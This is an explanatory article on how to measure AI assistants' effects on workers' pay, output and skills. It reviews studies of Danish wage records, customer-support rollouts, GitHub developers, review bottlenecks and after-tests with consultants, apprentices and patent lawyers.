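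Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but this gap existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Over the next two years, the users' pay and hours didn't change detectably relative to the other workers', and the main estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't change detectably either.

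Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the parallel-trends assumption didn't quite hold. The main estimates are corrected for this on the assumption that the earlier difference in growth would have continued. Month-by-month estimates without that correction rule out effects above 3%.

Difference-in-differences also can't detect a change that affects both groups equally. If chatbots had reduced every accountant's pay by 5%, the estimate would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard think a large effect of this kind is unlikely, partly because 99.5% of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. The 11 occupations also kept a stable share of all earnings in Denmark.

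### How can AI speed up work without changing pay or hours?

A large effect on one task can save little time overall if the task is a small part of the job. If AI reduces the time someone spends on writing by 30%, and writing takes up 10% of their week, they save 3% of the week, or 1.2 hours out of 40. Workers in an earlier version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), also saved an average of 3%, though that figure relied on their own estimates.

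Workers who save time with AI may still work the same hours. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Their employers may then get more work for the same hours and have no immediate reason to raise pay. If workers received half of a 3% gain, their pay would rise by 1.5%, which is too little for the study to rule out. The Danish results are therefore better evidence of who benefits from AI than of how much it helps people work.

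Workers who said they saved over an hour a day had no detectable increase in pay either. This is harder to explain because an hour is more than a tenth of a working day. They may have overestimated the saving, as METR's developers did, or their employers may have kept the benefit. Some workers may also value easier work enough to accept the same pay. The records don't show which of these explanations is right.

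### Do randomised and non-randomised estimates agree?

No published study appears to have estimated the effect of one AI assistant on the same staff both from a rollout and from a randomised trial. The software company in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues came close. In August 2020, before the main launch, it ran a pilot with about 50 agents and randomly gave the tool to about half of them. But the researchers didn't know which agents had been in the control group, so they compared 22 agents who got the tool with all the agents who didn't yet have it, which isn't a randomised comparison. The estimated gain was 10%, with an interval from about 2% to 19%, which is compatible with the main result of 15%.

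The Alibaba trial is the closest randomised counterpart to the software company's rollout. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, and using it shortened them by an estimated 4.1%, compared with 8.5% at the software company. Customer ratings rose at Alibaba but not at the software company. In both places, less skilled agents gained the most, while the quality of the best agents' work fell.

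The estimates may differ in size because the companies differed, so the gap doesn't show that the non-randomised estimate is wrong. Chats lasted about eight minutes at Alibaba and 43 at the software company, where agents spent much of the time diagnosing technical problems. The companies also used different models, and Alibaba's agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats.

Studies of software developers don't settle the matter either. The randomised estimate of 26% is close to the 24% that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found for engineers who chose to use coding agents at Microsoft, but lower than the 40.5% that Heilman and colleagues found for weeks of heavy Copilot use. The tools, years and definitions of use differ, so the close match may be a coincidence. In a wider review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments,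 and generally smaller gains in *natural experiments*, where researchers study a change they didn't arrange, but these studies also covered different kinds of work.

A company that distributes licences by lottery could cheaply run the missing test of difference-in-differences. It would use the method to compare the winners with the losers, and then with staff who never entered. If the two estimates were similar, the company could have more confidence in its results from launches without a lottery.

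### Launching to whole teams

The three workplace studies above measured individuals, not teams, and mostly gave the tool to individuals too, although Microsoft assigned some of its developers to Copilot by team. The Danish study measured employment at whole workplaces but not the output of teams. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers sent members of the same team to different training sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait. In the average team, the share of agents with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021, so the study can't show what happens when a whole team starts on the same day. If agents with the tool passed good answers on to teammates who didn't have it yet, the estimated gain is also too small.

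Teammates' results were similar even though each agent got the tool separately. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for this similarity, the standard error of their main estimate rose by about 38%.

To learn how the assistant affects teams, the support company would have to give it to whole teams at a time, in random order, and record each team's results for several months beforehand. It should not move staff between teams during the rollout. If it transferred its most enthusiastic AI users to the early teams, their skill would count as part of the assistant's effect.

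The company would also need most of its teams to take part. With 50 teams using the assistant, 50 waiting for it, and a correlation of 0.7 between each team's results before and after the launch, difference-in-differences has a standard error of about 2.3 cases a day. The smallest improvement the company could reliably detect is about 6.5 cases a day. Adjusting for earlier results by regression, instead of subtracting them, would lower that to about 6.

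There is even less evidence on launches of AI agents. Alibaba's August 2024 trial of a customer-service agent, published in 2026, assigned individual workers at random. Microsoft's engineers chose whether to use Copilot CLI. No published study appears to have introduced agents to whole teams in random order, although a company already planning to launch them in stages would only have to randomize the dates.

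## Does a lift on one task carry over to the organisation and last?

A buyer can draw the wrong conclusion from a one-day trial, even if it correctly measures how much the assistant improved performance, because the trial covers only one task, one model and one group of people. The company will use the assistant for years, on whole projects, with new staff and new models.

### When drafting is only part of the job

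Suppose drafting takes 30% of the time the support company spends on a complaint project, and a trial finds that the assistant halves it. The project then takes 15% less time. If reviewing is 20% of the project and AI-assisted drafts take a quarter longer to review, the saving shrinks further:

time saved = 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10%

Even an assistant that wrote drafts instantly could save no more than 30%.

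This assumes that the same people draft and review, so they can spend the time they save on drafting on reviewing instead. If different people do the two jobs, the slower group limits the company's output. Say the company's writers finish 10 plans a week and its managers can review 12. With AI the writers finish 15, but the company still gets only 12 approved plans, a rise of 20% instead of 50%, and the backlog grows by three plans a week. If the new drafts are harder to check and managers can review only nine a week, the company approves fewer plans than before.

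A trial that grades drafts would not measure any of this. The company should count approved plans and give each arm its own reviewers so that the hybrid teams' extra drafts don't delay the human-only teams' work.

### More code, but not many more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects. In the study, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* presented these results in September 2026.

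Demirer and colleagues compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents finish a task alone and submit it for review. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had submitted a pull request at the same time of year, one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters may by now be using AI privately. They then compared how much each developer's output had changed from its level in the previous 11 weeks. These are the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

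| Weekly output | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The headline 180% is the sum of 36% for autocomplete, 109% for interactive agents and 34% for autonomous agents, and the headline 30% is the sum of the two figures for releases. Because the estimates come from different people in 2022 and 2025, these totals describe a hypothetical developer who gained from every generation of tool in turn.

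Nobody assigned the tools at random, and developers may adopt a tool just as they get busy. To see how much this could matter, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool. Its adopters made 23% more commits, so a bias of that size is possible, but it is much smaller than 109%. The 36% for autocomplete also lies within the 6% to 46% interval from the randomised trials of GitHub Copilot.

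The figure for releases is less reliable. It leaves out most developers, who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. It was about 29% among adopters of Claude Code but close to zero among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent and of OpenAI's Codex, though the kinds of developer who adopted each tool may differ. Releases rose gradually, so some of the effect may come after week 30.

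### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If one stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

They chose the two parameters behind this formula to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the actual figure was 1.51. Applying the formula four more times, once for each remaining stage, predicts 1.09 times as many releases, and the actual figure was 1.10.

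Even with unlimited code, where A^(−3) falls to zero, the same calculation gives only about 9.5% more releases. In this model, autocomplete had therefore already produced nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster. Agents raised releases further, presumably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. But the model probably exaggerates the bottleneck, because developers in it can't use the time they save to test or review code.

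Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern by comparing internal data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of completed tasks in the firms' tracking systems didn't rise significantly. The estimates rule out an increase above 12%, but not a smaller gain that many firms would still pay for. They also found no sign that the completed tasks had become larger, a change that a count of tasks would miss.

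Reviews at these firms took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers instead approved more changes without comment. When a firm produces more code, its reviewers can evidently either spend more time on it or scrutinise it less, and only the extra time shows up as a delay.

Releasing more software doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The apps may be worse, or people may not be finding them.

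### Novelty, learning and new models

People often use a new tool intensively at first. In the first week after developers adopted an interactive agent, their commits were 259% above the usual level, more than twice the later effect. But the first-week increase for Docker, which is not an AI tool, was 413%, so an early surge is weak evidence about the effect of AI. The surge may occur because people are trying out a tool, or because they adopt it on the first day of a new project.

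Effects can also grow, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied. The tools were improving at the same time, so practice may not be the only cause. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gain declined, levelled off, and then rose sharply once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early adopters of Copilot, whose model didn't change during the months studied, showed no such growth. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models were the main cause, but they compared different people using different tools, so the comparison doesn't rule out learning.

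Measuring both arms repeatedly shows how the lift changes, but not whether staff are becoming more skilled. For that, the company needs an *after-test*, in which everyone works without AI. Suppose it tests its plan-writers twice, with these average scores (again fictional):

| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, AI group uses AI | 60 | 54 | +6 |
| Day 90, AI group uses AI | 66 | 57 | +9 |
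| Day 90, nobody uses AI | 55 | 57 | −2 |

The after-test suggests that the AI group learned slightly less than the control group, although a manager might infer the opposite from the lift's growth from 6 points to 9. That growth must have come from better use of the AI or from a better model. Some of the −2 on the after-test could also reflect the awkwardness of losing a familiar tool, and a second after-test a week later would help to show whether it does.

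This matters even to a company that plans to keep the assistant, because someone has to notice the assistant's mistakes. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that, in the longer term, AI may quietly remove the conditions in which people develop expertise.

### The consultants and the apprentices

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested consultants at the Boston Consulting Group when GPT-4 was ChatGPT's latest model. Most had no coding experience. One group got ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in how to use it. The control group got 20 minutes of training in how to use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and other public resources. Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute data-science tasks that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone.

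In a study by Wiles and colleagues, consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale set by the performance of professional data scientists. When they then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, there was no evidence that they did better than the control group. The researchers compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve.

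The abstract lists 573 participants, but 986 consultants enrolled and only 487 submitted work on the tasks. If AI affected who submitted, the measured gains could be too high or too low. Participants took the post-test after about three hours of work, which isn't long to learn data science by any method.

The trial by Brosch and colleagues with 673 German IT apprentices was more encouraging. Using ChatGPT Pro raised apprentices' scores on the tasks by 26 to 44 percentage points. After each task, apprentices answered four questions about it without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT Pro did no worse on these questions than the control group, and for several tasks they did better.

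Differences between the control groups may explain part of the contrast. The consultants without AI could learn from Stack Overflow, whereas the apprentices without AI had no internet at all. AI also made apprentices more likely to attempt the hardest tasks, and people probably learn little from a task they give up on. The apprentices worked under conditions copied from their official exams, so the comparison makes sense for education but is less relevant to workplaces, where staff can at least search the web. Questions asked minutes after a task also don't measure what people will remember a month later.

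### Google's trial with patent lawyers

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) ran a test long enough to address this question. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, they randomly gave two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an unreleased Google drafting tool. The lawyers drafted patents from simulated inventors' materials after 10 days and again after 90. Patent attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

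Lawyers with AI wrote patent drafts that scored 0.34 SD higher after 10 days and 0.38 SD higher after 90 days (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). The lift lasted, but the 0.04 SD difference is far too small to show that it grew. Junior lawyers (under seven years' experience) gained more than senior ones.

On day 90, everyone also corrected a patent application without AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, reports that the senior lawyers outscored their controls by 0.45 SD. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors had more high scores and more low ones. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI made performance more equal but skills less equal.

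The finding about juniors rests on only 24 people who took the after-test, seven of them controls. The unadjusted standard error of the difference between groups of 17 and seven is √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45 SD, so the confidence interval extends roughly 0.9 SD in each direction. Juniors may have gained or lost as much skill as seniors gained. A split in the scores of 17 people isn't strong evidence either.

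The gain among seniors is more believable, though its cause is uncertain. They may have improved through practice, because they spent three months correcting an AI's drafts and the after-test measured how well they corrected drafts. The trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes AI access "supplemented by corresponding training", so some of the benefit may come from the training. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole protocol. Google paid for the study and employs six of its seven authors, and the participating firms draft patents for Google.

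### Does AI build skill or erode it?

Other studies that tested people after they had used AI had mixed results. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more on a test the next day than people who practised without it, despite making less effort. People who only saw an AI-written cover letter did as well as those who had practised with the tool, so the tool may teach by example. But Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people gave up sooner and did worse on their own after using AI.

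Unplanned outages can also serve as after-tests. Brosch and colleagues note that the customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept their productivity gains when the AI tool stopped working. They also cite a study in which software engineers who handed whole coding tasks to AI learned less. Plausibly, people learn when they study what the AI produces but not when they only pass it on. The support company could test this by randomly assigning some staff to explain each AI-assisted plan before submitting it, then comparing their after-test scores with those of other staff.

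### What has to match the decision?

Each of these trials is a good enough test of its own question, but a buyer has to check how closely that question resembles theirs.

| Feature | What it should match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the company delivers | Lines of code, for a firm that sells finished software |
| Comparison | The tools staff would otherwise have | Apprentices without internet access |
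| People | The staff's experience, including with AI | Consultants new to data science, for a team of data scientists |
| Time | How long staff will use the tool | Two 90-minute tasks |
| Tool and training | What the company will buy and provide | A custom tool that isn't on sale |

A trial that differs from a real workplace is still useful if it's clear which way the difference skews the result. Web search would probably have helped the apprentices in the control group, so the gain of 26 to 44 points is best read as an upper estimate for a workplace that already has web search.

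The model is the hardest feature to match, because a trial takes months and publication takes longer. The lawyers' trial was due to run from May to December 2025, and the paper came out in September 2026. A lift can change a great deal in that time. In the GitHub data, the effect on commits rose from 36% with 2022's autocomplete tools to 109% with 2025's agents, while the effect on releases rose only from 10% to 20%. Estimates for finished output may therefore go out of date more slowly than estimates for a single task, as long as people remain the bottleneck.

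The lift also tends to grow as users get better at working with AI and to shrink as the control group gets better tools, so adding a fixed percentage per year won't correct an old estimate.

### Are old trials still useful?

Defenders of older trials argue that, even if the numbers are out of date, the trials still show how to design a test and who gains most from AI. The claim about test design holds up well. With both autocomplete and agents, gains shrank between writing code and releasing it, so measuring finished output is still good advice, as it was in 2022. Trials also need an after-test, whichever model they use.

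The evidence on who gains is mixed. In work done with AI, the least skilled or experienced people have fairly consistently gained most, across several years and models. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved the quality of law students' work only slightly and inconsistently, with the largest improvements among the weakest students. Less experienced support agents gained most from a GPT-3 tool, and junior lawyers gained most from Google's tool in 2025. The pattern may not apply to skill without AI, where the senior lawyers were the ones with a clear gain. Among the apprentices, those who knew more about using AI generally gained more, so inexperience at the job and inexperience with the tool can have opposite effects.

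The answer also depends on whether the company measures the gain as a percentage or as added output. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of GitHub developers and by 62% among the most active. But the least active had been making 0.4 commits a week and the most active 20.7, so the agents added about 0.9 commits a week for the first group and 12.8 for the second. A company with a limited number of licences might give them to the least active developers because their percentage gain is larger, and so forgo most of the extra output.
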